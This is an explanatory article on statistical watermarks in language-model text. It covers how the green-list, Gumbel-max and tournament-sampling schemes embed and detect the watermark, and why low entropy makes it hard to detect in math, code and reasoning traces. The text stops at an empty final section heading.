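# Why text watermarks are weak in math, code and reasoning traces

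## How a watermark is written into text and detected

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that a language model produces. Readers cannot see it, but anyone who holds a secret key can test for it and estimate how likely it is that the model wrote the text. The pattern is made from word choices that hardly matter. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates this with "The weather today was cold and", which a model can continue with either "overcast" or "grey", and "2 + 2 =", which it can continue only with "4". The key can be used to choose between "overcast" and "grey", which leaves detectable evidence in the text, but the sum offers no such choice. Mathematics and program code have many places where only one continuation is right, so watermarks tend to be weak there.

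Besides watermarking, developers can log every response and search the log later, which raises privacy problems, or train a classifier to tell machine prose from human prose. Classifiers make mistakes, and they should become less accurate as models write more like people. Like watermarks, logs have trouble with predictable text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, pointed out in his 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that a log cannot separate text that only the model would have written from text that anyone might write, such as a list of the first hundred primes.

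### From probabilities to a token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol, and a model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the network gives every token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. Software outside the network then draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, gives the example of the prompt "the capital of Germany is". The draw is random in principle, but "Berlin" has so much of the probability that a good model will produce it practically every time.

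Two common settings change the distribution before the draw. Temperature divides all the logits by a constant. A temperature below one widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, and a temperature above one narrows it. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so no randomness remains. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 95%, and rescales them. If one token already has a probability of 99%, it is the only one kept and is always chosen. A watermark acts after these settings, so it can use only the randomness that remains.

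Entropy measures how much randomness that is. For a distribution with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p ln p,

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.693 nats. If one token has 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is −(0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.056 nats, about a twelfth as much. It reaches zero when one token is certain, and ten equally likely tokens give 2.303.

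### Replacing chance with a key

A language model normally uses a random number generator to choose each token. A sampling-based watermark replaces the generator with a pseudorandom function, which calculates numbers from a secret key and the last few tokens. The same key and tokens always give the same numbers, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi in place of dice. The game feels no different, but someone who knows pi could work out from a record of the moves that they came from pi.

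*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates watermarking with a toy scheme. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, "overcast" and "grey", each with a probability of 50%. At every step, the keyed function returns a number between 0 and 1, and the sampler writes "overcast" if the number is 0.5 or less and "grey" otherwise. The words look random to a reader, but someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether each word matches its number. They always match in watermarked text, but only about half the time in text written without the key. If "overcast" instead has a probability of 99%, the sampler writes it for any number up to 0.99, so its appearance is almost no evidence that the key was used.

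The detector needs the text and the key but not the model, so detection takes little compute. Working without the model is also close to unavoidable because, as Li and colleagues note, whoever checks a text generally lacks the prompt and so cannot reconstruct the model's token probabilities. Without those probabilities, a basic detector cannot distinguish tokens that were open choices from tokens that were forced, so it counts them all alike.

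Designers must choose how many preceding tokens, called the window, feed the function. Aaronson told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the OpenAI prototype scored strings of five tokens. Editing one word changes the keyed numbers at every later position whose window includes it, so a longer window lets a single edit affect more positions. With a very short window, an outsider can start to work out the pattern by counting which words follow which. A repeated string produces the same keyed numbers each time, which can make unwatermarked text look watermarked, so careful detectors count each repeated string only once.

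### Three rules for choosing the token

The schemes differ mainly in how the keyed numbers influence the choice of token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a green-list watermark, in which the function splits the vocabulary into green and red tokens at each step. The sampler adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token before the softmax. If the only two candidates are a green token and a red token with equal probability, δ = 2 raises the green token's probability from 50% to 88%. The detector counts green tokens. A stricter version bans red tokens outright, so the model cannot write "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is red, even though "Obama" almost always comes next. The softer rule usually allows a near-certain token even if it is red.

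Aaronson's Gumbel-max watermark does not change the logits. The function gives each candidate token a number r between 0 and 1, and the sampler picks the token with the largest value of r^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. Between two equally likely tokens, the one with the larger r wins. A token with a probability of 1% has its r raised to the hundredth power, so it needs an r extremely close to 1 to be picked. The detector looks up the r of each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r), which is large when r is near 1. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) explains that the r values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unwatermarked text and tend to be higher in watermarked text, unless the model had only one possible token. A drawback of this rule is that a given prompt and key always produce the same response.

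*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which chooses tokens by tournament sampling. In a three-round version, the sampler draws eight candidates from the model's distribution, with repeats allowed, and pairs them off. For each round, a keyed function gives every token a score of 0 or 1. The higher-scoring token in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. In the final round of Raschka's worked example, "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, so "grey" goes into the text. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text, since winning tokens tend to have more 1s. If all eight candidates are the same token, the scores have no effect on the choice. The published experiments mostly use 30 rounds, which would require drawing about a billion candidates, so practical implementations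 adjust the probabilities round by round instead. Google uses the scheme in Gemini, and Anthropic has adopted a version for Claude.

### Biased and distortion-free schemes

The green-list rule is biased because it makes some tokens more likely than the model did. Gumbel-max is distortion-free, as is tournament sampling with two competitors per match, which means that every token keeps exactly its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. For any single key and context, the outcome may be fixed in advance, but someone reading one response can't tell. Looking back in 2025 in *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson described this as changing how the sampler uses the probabilities without changing the probabilities themselves. Many people found this counterintuitive because they had assumed that a watermark must reduce the quality of the text.

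Evidence from use supports the theory, at least for chat. Dathathri and colleagues compared roughly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02 percent, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The definition of distortion-free covers only one token at a time. A long response can reuse the same window of preceding tokens, which produces the same keyed numbers and can push the text into loops. To prevent this, SynthID-Text turns the watermark off whenever a window recurs within a response. A distortion-free scheme also doesn't let the operator accept worse text for a stronger signal, as raising δ does with a green list. Tournament sampling allows a similar tradeoff if each match has more than two competitors, but it is then no longer distortion-free.

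### Detection as a statistical test

A detector's score means little until one knows what scores ordinary text gets. The test therefore starts from the assumption that whoever wrote the text did so without the key, and asks how surprising the score would be in that case. The answer is the p-value: the probability that unwatermarked text would score at least as high. For a green list the calculation is short. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones by luck, and the detector computes

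z = (green tokens − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

A z-score above 4 corresponds to a p-value below about 3 in 100,000. One 36-token passage in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' paper had 28 green tokens, where 9 would be expected without a watermark, which gives a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts it wrongly flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of watermarked texts it catches. A stricter threshold lowers both, so the choice of threshold depends on which error is worse. The green-list experiments used about 200 tokens of news-style text, with half the vocabulary green. With δ = 2 and a threshold of z = 4, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked samples and flagged none of the human-written ones. With δ = 1, it caught 76.7%. Most of the misses at δ = 2 were low-entropy texts, such as passages the model had memorised.

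A p-value alone does not give the probability that a person wrote the text, because that probability also depends on how common watermarked text is. Even with a 1% false-positive rate, scanning a million human-written documents would produce about 10,000 false alarms. The promised rate also has to hold in practice. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested *TextSeal*, Meta's watermark based on Gumbel-max, on a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages and found that false alarms stayed within the promised rate.

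Many papers report the AUC instead, a single figure that gives the chance that the detector scores a random watermarked text above a random unwatermarked one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect separation. The AUC is useful for comparing methods, but it can be high even for a detector that is too unreliable to use for accusing anyone. For example, if the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked texts form two bell curves of equal width, with centres 1.5 standard deviations apart, the AUC is about 86%, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the detector catches only about 20% of the watermarked texts.

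Even a very small p-value supports only a limited conclusion. Anthropic says a detection shows that Claude was probably involved at some point, but not whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Failing to find the watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because another company's model would use a different key or none at all.

### Reasoning traces and distillation

Many current models write out a chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. They generate the trace token by token, like any other text, so the same sampler can watermark it.

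Reasoning traces are valuable because other models can learn from them. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter teacher solve mathematics problems and kept 2,400 of its unwatermarked traces, filtered for quality and correct answers. Training a 3-billion-parameter student on these traces raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 64.5% to 75.5%. A company that builds a teacher may well want to know whether a competitor has trained on its traces without permission. It may also want to keep its own models' output out of its next training set, which requires recognising that output in a large collection of text.

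Depending on the case, the company might have one trace of a few thousand tokens, a corpus that mixes its own traces with other people's, or only access to a finished student model whose training data it has never seen.

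## Why a near-certain token carries almost no signal

Under all three selection rules, watermarked tokens get higher detector scores on average than unwatermarked ones. This average difference is the signal, and its size depends on how uncertain the model's choice of token was. A 50/50 choice between two tokens has 0.693 nats of entropy, while a 99/1 choice has only 0.056.

Unwatermarked tokens also score high or low by chance, so the detector has to distinguish the watermark's signal from this noise. Over T tokens, the signal grows in proportion to T, while the chance variations partly cancel, so the noise in the total grows only in proportion to √T. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore grows with √T. If the signal per token falls to a tenth, the detector needs a hundred times as many tokens to reach the same ratio.

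### The green list

Suppose that half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5) and the boost δ is 2. Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its weight in the softmax by α = e^δ, which is 7.39 here. If the green tokens together had probability g before the boost, afterwards they have

αg / (αg + 1 − g).

At the 50/50 step, both candidates are green a quarter of the time and both are red a quarter of the time, and the boost makes no difference in either case. In the remaining half, only one candidate is green, and the boost raises its probability from 50% to 88%. The chance that the chosen token is green is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.69, compared with 0.50 in unwatermarked text.

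Suppose that at the 99/1 step the model spreads the last 1% over many tokens, half of them green. When the leading token is green, the total probability of green tokens, g, is 0.995, and the boost raises it to 0.999. When the leading token is red, the boost raises g from 0.005 to 0.036. The average after the boost is 0.518, so a text made entirely of such steps would have 51.8% green tokens, compared with 50% by chance. With half the vocabulary green, the z-score is 2√T times the excess over 50%, where T is the number of tokens. Reaching z = 4 takes about 110 tokens of 50/50 choices, but about 13,000 tokens of 99/1 choices.

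Real texts mix many kinds of distribution, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues summarise them with a quantity they call spike entropy:

S = Σ p / (1 + mp), where m = (1 − γ)(α − 1) / (1 + γ(α − 1)).

With the settings above, m is 0.76. Spike entropy is not measured in nats and does not fall to zero. It is 1/(1 + m), or 0.57, when one token is certain, and it approaches 1 when the model spreads its probability over a large vocabulary. Their theorem says that if the average spike entropy over T tokens is S, the expected number of green tokens is at least

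T × S × γα / (1 + γ(α − 1)).

The last factor is 0.88 here. For a certain token, the product is exactly 0.5, the green share expected by chance. The spike entropy is 0.724 for the 50/50 step and 0.574 for the 99/1 step, so the theorem guarantees expected green shares of at least 0.638 and 0.506. The exact values are slightly higher, at 0.69 and 0.518.

The bound also underestimated the number of green tokens in real text. In the experiments with 200-token news passages, the average spike entropy was 0.807, which guarantees 142 green tokens, but the passages had 159.5 on average. The detector needed about 128 to reach z = 4. All of its misses were in the quarter of passages with the lowest spike entropy.

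*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same bound to text with much less freedom. It models the spike entropies of low-entropy watermarked text with a curve whose average is 0.608. A 200-token text then has an expected 107 green tokens, only seven more than chance would produce. Even with the threshold lowered to z = 2, which wrongly flags 2.3% of unwatermarked texts, the detector needs 114 green tokens and misses 84% of watermarked texts. The true miss rate is probably lower, because the calculation treats the guaranteed minimum for the average number of green tokens as the actual average. But a few more green tokens would not make the test reliable.

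### Gumbel-max

The Gumbel-max detector scores each token as −ln(1 − R), where R is the token's keyed number. In unwatermarked text, this score follows an exponential distribution with a mean and variance of 1, and the total over T tokens follows a gamma distribution with a mean of T. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) used the gamma distribution to calculate exact p-values instead of the bell-curve approximation behind a z-score.

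In watermarked text, R tends to be higher, especially for unlikely tokens. Fernandez and colleagues show that the expected score of a chosen token with probability p is the harmonic number of 1/p. The harmonic number of a whole number n is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, and a standard formula extends it to the values in between.

A certain token has 1/p = 1 and an expected score of 1, exactly as in unwatermarked text. At the 50/50 step, 1/p is 2 and the expected score is 1 + 1/2, so the signal is 0.5. At the 99/1 step, the likely token has an expected score of 1.0065. The unlikely one, if the whole 1% belongs to a single token, has an expected score of 5.19. The average signal is

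0.99 × 0.0065 + 0.01 × 4.19 = 0.048.

Nearly nine tenths of the signal comes from the one step in a hundred where the sampler picks the unlikely token. A run of 50 steps at these odds has a 60% chance of containing no unlikely token, which leaves the detector with almost no evidence.

For a whole text, the expected total satisfies

E[total score] ≥ T + (π²/6 − 1) × (sum of the entropies),

where π²/6 − 1 is about 0.645. Fernandez and colleagues state the bound using only the probabilities of the tokens that the sampler chose. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) gives a tight bound in terms of the entropy of the whole next-token distribution, which is the quantity used here. There is a ceiling as well. The harmonic number of n is never more than 1 + ln n, so the signal can't exceed the entropy itself. Each nat of entropy thus yields between 0.645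 and 1 unit of signal. The 50/50 step yields 0.72 per nat and the 99/1 step 0.86.

### Tournament sampling

A tournament is easiest to analyse one round at a time. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) explains how a candidate token gets a score of 0 or 1. The software hashes the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate, and the score depends only on whether the result is odd or even. Unwatermarked text therefore scores 1/2 on average.

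Draw two candidates from the model's distribution. The probability that they are the same token is Σp², known as the collision probability. In that case there is nothing to choose between and the expected score stays at 1/2. If the candidates differ, the winner has a score of 1 unless both have 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected score is 3/4. The signal from one round is therefore

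(1/4)(1 − Σp²).

This is (1/4)(1 − 0.5) = 0.125 for the 50/50 step and (1/4)(1 − 0.9802) = 0.005 for the 99/1 step. The drop is steeper than under Gumbel-max, where an unlikely token that wins gets a very high score. In one round of a tournament, such a token can score at most 1.

Anthropic writes that the watermark "isn't applied" where the text requires one exact output. The watermark weakens in proportion to how often the candidate tokens match, so the software doesn't have to detect these places.

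Each additional round adds signal, but less than the round before. In the 50/50 case, the second round adds 0.109 on average, compared with 0.125 for the first, because the first has often already tilted the choice towards one token. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the underlying theorem from the SynthID-Text paper, that a two-candidate round raises the expected collision probability unless one token was already certain. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) extends the result to every existing distortion-free watermark built in layers. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that SynthID-Text offers a detector that gives later rounds less weight because they add less signal.

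The table gives the signal for each rule and the number of tokens needed for the expected total to reach four standard deviations above the unwatermarked average.

| Rule | Signal at 50/50 | Signal at 99/1 | Tokens at 50/50 | Tokens at 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, δ = 2 | 0.19 | 0.018 | 110 | 13,000 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.5 | 0.048 | 64 | 6,900 |
| Tournament, one round | 0.125 | 0.005 | 256 | 163,000 |

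The signals are in different units, so only the token counts are comparable between rows. The tournament row understates the strength of the scheme in use, which typically has 30 rounds. Under every rule, though, the near-certain text must be more than a hundred times as long.

### How many tokens a detector needs

For the unweighted Gumbel-max test, these quantities give a simple law relating the length of a text to its entropy. The total score of an unwatermarked text has a mean of T and a standard deviation of √T. To flag only one such text in a thousand, the detector must put its threshold about 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, at T + 3.09√T. If H is the mean entropy per token, the total for a watermarked text averages at least T + 0.645HT. About half of the watermarked texts pass the threshold when these two quantities are equal:

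0.645HT = 3.09√T, so T = (3.09 / 0.645H)² ≈ 23 / H².

At a mean entropy of 1 nat, the detector needs about 23 tokens. At 0.3 nats it needs about 255, and at 0.1 nats about 2,300.

Aaronson proved in 2022 that the required length grows in this way, with the inverse square of mean entropy, according to Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*. The constant 23 depends on several approximations:

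- The threshold assumes that the total follows a bell curve. The gamma distribution has a longer upper tail, and the exact threshold changes the three figures to roughly 31, 285 and 2,400 tokens.
- The calculation uses the minimum signal of 0.645 per nat. At the maximum of 1 per nat, the required length would be less than half as great.
- Even odds of detection is a lenient target. Fernandez and colleagues bound the variance of watermarked scores at π²/6 per token for given token probabilities. If the variance is that large, catching 95% of the texts takes about 2.8 times as many tokens.
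- T counts only the tokens that the detector scores. Detectors skip repeated strings, and formatted text has many of them.

Fernandez and colleagues give an example of unwatermarked text with a long run of line breaks. A green-list detector that counted every repeat computed a p-value of 10⁻²¹ for it. Programs also contain repetition, so a 2,300-token program may have considerably fewer than 2,300 tokens to score once repeats are excluded.

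The square in the law comes from dilution. Suppose a text consists of 100 even choices between two tokens. Gumbel-max adds an expected 50 points of signal, and the standard deviation is 10, so the expected total is five standard deviations above the unwatermarked average. Adding 900 forced tokens leaves the signal at 50, but their random scores raise the standard deviation to about 32, so the expected total is only 1.6 standard deviations above average. About one in 17 unwatermarked texts would score that high.

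As Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued, a low-entropy stretch does no harm if the passage around it has enough total entropy, but the total needed rises with the length of the text. By the law above, a text of 100 tokens needs about 48 nats in total, one of 1,000 tokens about 150, and one of 10,000 about 480. The watermark in a short comment at the top of a long program may therefore be detectable if the comment is tested alone, but not if the whole file is tested.

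Lattimore, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked whether a better test could avoid the inverse-square law. The Gumbel-max score is a logarithm, so even a token that is strong evidence of a watermark can't raise the total by much. The same limit applies to the sums of 0s and 1s used in tournament sampling, and he argues that no test that adds up scores of this kind can avoid the law. His alternative scores a token by 1/√(1 − R), up to a maximum. A token chosen despite a probability of 1% has a typical R of 0.993, which scores 5 under the logarithm and 12 under the alternative. The averages for unwatermarked text are 1 and about 2.

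If every step has the same slightly uncertain distribution, such as 99/1, the new test needs a text length that grows roughly with the inverse of the entropy instead of the inverse square. In brief tests, it outperformed the usual score on such artificial examples but was slightly worse on real language. Lattimore suspects that logarithmic and constant factors are the cause. His analysis also shows that when most tokens are certain and a few are even choices, the length still grows with the inverse square unless the detector can estimate which steps were uncertain.

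He also gives a minimum text length for any distortion-free scheme that chooses tokens one at a time, even if the detector has the model. With both error rates at one in a thousand, the text must have at least 5.5/H tokens, where H is the mean entropy in nats. At 0.1 nats the minimum is 55 tokens, far below the 2,300 that the plain test needs, so better methods have much room for improvement at low entropy. At zero entropy the minimum is infinite, so no improvement is possible.

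### Why a stronger boost is no remedy

Raising a green list's δ does not work for some text, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the loop header "for (i=0; i<n; i++)" as an example. A person and a model would both write it, so a reader can't tell from the words which of them did. A watermark could mark the line only by changing it, and if the sampler replaces "++" with "--", the loop counts in the wrong direction.

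At the 99/1 step, the watermark can add little signal without damaging the text. When the leading token is green, the boost has almost no effect, because green tokens already have 99.5% of the probability. Most of the signal has to come from steps where the leading token is red and the sampler picks a green alternative. That swap is harmless at the 50/50 step, where the model gave both tokens equal probability, but at the 99/1 step it usually replaces the right token with a worse one. The table shows the effect of increasing the boost on a text made entirely of 99/1 steps, again with half the vocabulary green.

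| Boost δ | Expected green share | Tokens needed for z = 4 | Departures from the 99% token, per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | no signal | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 118,000 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.518 | 13,000 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.546 | 1,900 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 88 | 21.8 |

With δ = 5, the detector needs only 88 tokens, but about 19 of them would differ from the token to which the model assigned 99% probability, which would break most programs. With δ = 2, the sampler departs from the leading token more than twice as often as it would without a watermark, and the detector still needs 13,000 tokens. The strict version, which bans red tokens altogether, makes any text of 16 tokens or more detectable, whatever its entropy, because every token is green. But it also makes half of the forced tokens impossible to write. *CATMark* (2025) describes the same dilemma for code. Changing a confident prediction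 can stop the program from working, while leaving it alone produces too few green tokens to detect.

In chat, where many words are interchangeable, strengthening the watermark improves detection with much less loss of quality. Fernandez and colleagues tested a green list on a 7-billion-parameter chat model answering 1,000 general prompts, with a quarter of the vocabulary green and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. With a window of four tokens, raising δ from 1 to 4 increased the share of texts detected from 2% to 88%. The measured similarity in meaning between watermarked and unwatermarked answers fell only from 0.62 to 0.57.

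In the same paper, watermarking did more harm to code. Without a watermark, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model solved 12.8% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. With a green list and δ = 1, it solved between 6.7% and 11.6% across windows of one or more tokens. With Gumbel-max, it solved 12.8% for every window. The counts are small (at worst, 11 problems solved instead of 21), and a 30-billion-parameter model showed no loss at the window sizes the paper highlights, one and four tokens.

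The drop also can't have come directly from near-certain tokens. In this test, the software always chose the top token after the boost, so with δ = 1 a green token could overtake a red one only if the red one was less than 2.7 times as likely. The boost must have done its harm at steps where the next token was less certain, at a strength that was almost undetectable in chat. Evidently, the boost can break a program even where the model has more than one plausible way to continue. A distortion-free scheme carries no more of this risk than ordinary sampling.

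Distortion-free schemes have no δ, but operators can make a similar trade by raising the temperature. In the chat test, raising it from 0.8 to 1.1 increased Gumbel-max detection from 43% to 80%, again with a window of four tokens. At a temperature of 2, a 99/1 choice becomes roughly 91/9, and its entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.31 nats. By the length law, detection then needs about a thirtieth as much text, but the model writes the unlikely token nine times in a hundred instead of once.

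## How much entropy math, code and reasoning traces contain

Researchers who study how models reason have measured the entropy of reasoning traces on a large scale, mostly for purposes other than watermarking. Their measurements let us apply the length law to real text as well as to invented distributions such as 99/1.

### Reasoning traces

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of tokens that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote while working on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. The model wrote more than a million tokens at a temperature of 1.0. Entropy was below 0.01 nats for 50.64% of the tokens and above 0.672 nats for only 20%.

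With two possible tokens, an entropy of 0.01 nats means the likelier one has a probability of about 99.87%. The 99/1 choice in the earlier calculations has an entropy of 0.056 nats, so it is more uncertain than half the tokens in these traces. An entropy of 0.672 nats corresponds to about a 60/40 choice. So out of every ten tokens, about five are nearly certain, two are at least as uncertain as a 60/40 choice, and three are in between.

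The length law depends on the mean entropy, which is at least 0.137 nats according to these percentages. The top fifth of tokens contributes at least 0.2 × 0.672 = 0.134 nats to the mean, and the middle group adds at least 0.003. The percentages set no upper limit, but if the top fifth averages between 1 and 1.5 nats, the mean is between 0.20 and 0.50. The calculations below use 0.137 as a minimum and 0.3 as a plausible guess.

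The less certain tokens supply nearly all of this entropy. The half of the tokens with the lowest entropy can contribute at most 0.005 nats to the mean, less than 4% of the total. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, found the same imbalance in a much larger sample of 45.9 million tokens. The tokens came from three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on seven datasets. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total. DeepSeek made these models by training Qwen models on traces from its larger R1 model. Both studies cover this same family, and models from other companies may have a different distribution.

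### Which tokens are uncertain

Wang and colleagues also ranked tokens by their average entropy, leaving out any that appeared 100 times or fewer. Many of the highest-entropy tokens, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", connect one step of an argument to the next. Others, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define", introduce an assumption or a definition. The lowest-entropy tokens were often word endings, fragments of source code and parts of mathematical expressions. In a passage that alternates between sentences and equations, most of the watermark's signal will therefore come from the sentences.

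The paper calls the uncertain tokens "forking tokens" because the choice of one can send the reasoning in a different direction. To test this, the researchers had the model solve AIME problems again, with one temperature for tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature of the forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering the temperature of the others. Raising it worked much better for the forking tokens than for the others, because raising it for the others could make the model write nonsense.

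This is encouraging for watermarking because it gives developers a reason to preserve the entropy that watermarks use. It also suggests that an operator could strengthen a watermark with less harm to the output by raising the temperature only where the model is already uncertain, not across the whole text. The temperature for digits and symbols would stay unchanged.

Most forking tokens are probably smaller choices than the changes of plan their name suggests. A 10,000-token trace with the measured distribution has about 2,000 tokens above 0.672 nats, and no solution changes its method that often. A few of these tokens may determine whether the model factors an equation or substitutes a variable. Many others must be variations in phrasing, such as "thus" instead of "so".

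Variations in phrasing help a watermark because there are so many of them. Suppose a trace of 10,000 tokens contained only 30 real decisions, each an even choice between two options, and every other token were certain. Gumbel-max would add an expected 15 points of signal to a total with a standard deviation of 100, so the watermark would be undetectable. The 2,000 tokens that are actually uncertain supply at least 860 points. Watermarking the phrasing is also safe, since a proof that uses "thus" is as good as one that uses "so".

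Uncertain tokens are concentrated in some parts of a trace. Guan and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" become frequent when a model is stuck. In one of their examples, a model solves a geometry problem correctly, makes a small arithmetic error while checking the answer, and then repeatedly tries and fails to resolve the contradiction. Their software uses this pattern to stop unproductive reasoning early. It divides the average entropy of the most recent tokens by the average for the whole trace so far, and ends the reasoning if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

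Such a method would weaken a watermark by shortening the trace and by removing a part with unusually high entropy. Someone who edits traces before training a student model on them could do the same unintentionally. Detours and abandoned attempts are natural things to cut, and they probably carry more watermark signal per token than the clean derivation that remains.

### Mathematics, code and prose compared

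*WaterMod* (2025) reports that a model's text had lower average entropy for mathematics and code than for web text, whether measured in nats or as spike entropy. The model answered school-level word problems from GSM8K, wrote short Python programs for MBPP+, and continued web text from C4.

Spike entropies from earlier work suggest that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' news passages had about six times as much entropy per token as the low-entropy text that Lu and colleagues modelled. The news passages had an average spike entropy of 0.807, slightly more than if every token were an even choice among three candidates, which would give a mean entropy of 1.1 nats. The low-entropy text averaged 0.608. A text has that average if about a quarter of its tokens are even choices between two candidates and the rest are certain, which gives a mean entropy of 0.18 nats. These conversions are approximate because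 other mixtures with the same spike entropy would have somewhat different means. The news figure also comes from an older model, and current chat models may write more predictable prose.

Programs have the further disadvantage of being short. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) points out that a user often asks only for the body of one function, so the output has fewer tokens than a typical piece of prose.

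*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that token-level figures tend to underestimate the entropy of whole sequences in constrained text, and proposes to watermark by choosing among complete alternatives instead of single tokens. The gain from this is limited because, by the chain rule of probability, the entropy of a whole answer equals the sum of its token entropies, averaged over all the answers the model might give. A measurement that follows only a few of these answers, such as the most likely one, can miss some of the entropy. But if the tokens are nearly forced in every possible answer, choosing among complete answers cannot add entropy. The paper places code and factual question answering among the tasks with less variety than those it studies.

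### What lowers entropy

Reinforcement learning can make a model's choices more predictable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, and software checks the answers. A common method scores each solution by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, the correct ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in wrong solutions less likely. Repeated many times, this can concentrate probability on a few successful ways of writing a solution. Researchers call a severe loss of entropy during this training "entropy collapse".

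By the length law, halving a model's mean entropy would quadruple the number of tokens needed to detect a watermark.

Wang and colleagues found that entropy collapse is not inevitable. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model for 1,360 steps and compared which tokens were in the most uncertain fifth before and after. The two sets overlapped by 86.67%, and entropy changed mostly in tokens that were uncertain to begin with. The overlap alone doesn't show how much entropy is left for a watermark, since all the uncertain tokens could lose half their entropy and keep the same ranking. But the researchers also describe the overall changes as gradual and fairly small. In the million-token sample, which came from a finished reasoning model, a fifth of the tokens still had more than 0.672 nats of entropy.

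The training method affects how much entropy remains. Wang and colleagues obtained higher overall entropy when they updated the model using only the most uncertain 20% of tokens than when they used 10%, 50% or all of them. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way also scored 11.04 points higher on AIME 2025 and 7.71 points higher on AIME 2024 than one trained on every token. The method that left the most entropy for a watermark therefore also improved accuracy at this size, but the 8-billion-parameter model showed no such gain.

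Training algorithms also limit how much a token's probability can change in one update, which affects variety. If the cap is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one with 50% can rise to 60%. Wang and colleagues used an algorithm called DAPO, which raises the cap so that unlikely tokens have more room to grow.

Lowering the temperature removes a larger share of the entropy from lopsided choices than from nearly even ones. When the temperature drops from 1 to 0.5, the entropy of a 99/1 choice falls from 0.056 to 0.001 nats, that of an 80/20 choice from 0.50 to 0.22, and that of a 60/40 choice from 0.67 to 0.62. The entropy of an even choice doesn't change. A moderate reduction in temperature therefore has little effect on the two-way choices that matter most to a watermark.

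Top-p sampling removes all the entropy from steps where the model is only slightly uncertain. With a limit of 95% and two candidate tokens, it leaves only one candidate at any step with less than about 0.2 nats of entropy. The loss is modest in a reasoning trace where highly uncertain tokens hold most of the entropy, but it could be serious in a program made up largely of slightly uncertain tokens.

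Entropy should also be lower for larger models and easier problems. If a model's probabilities are accurate on a body of text, its mean entropy equals its mean prediction error, measured as −ln p of the token that comes next. Larger models usually have lower prediction error, so they should also have lower entropy. Easier problems should lower entropy by making the next token more predictable. The trace measurements do not isolate either effect, because Wang and colleagues measured one model on hard problems and Guan and colleagues pooled three model sizes.

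### Applying the length law

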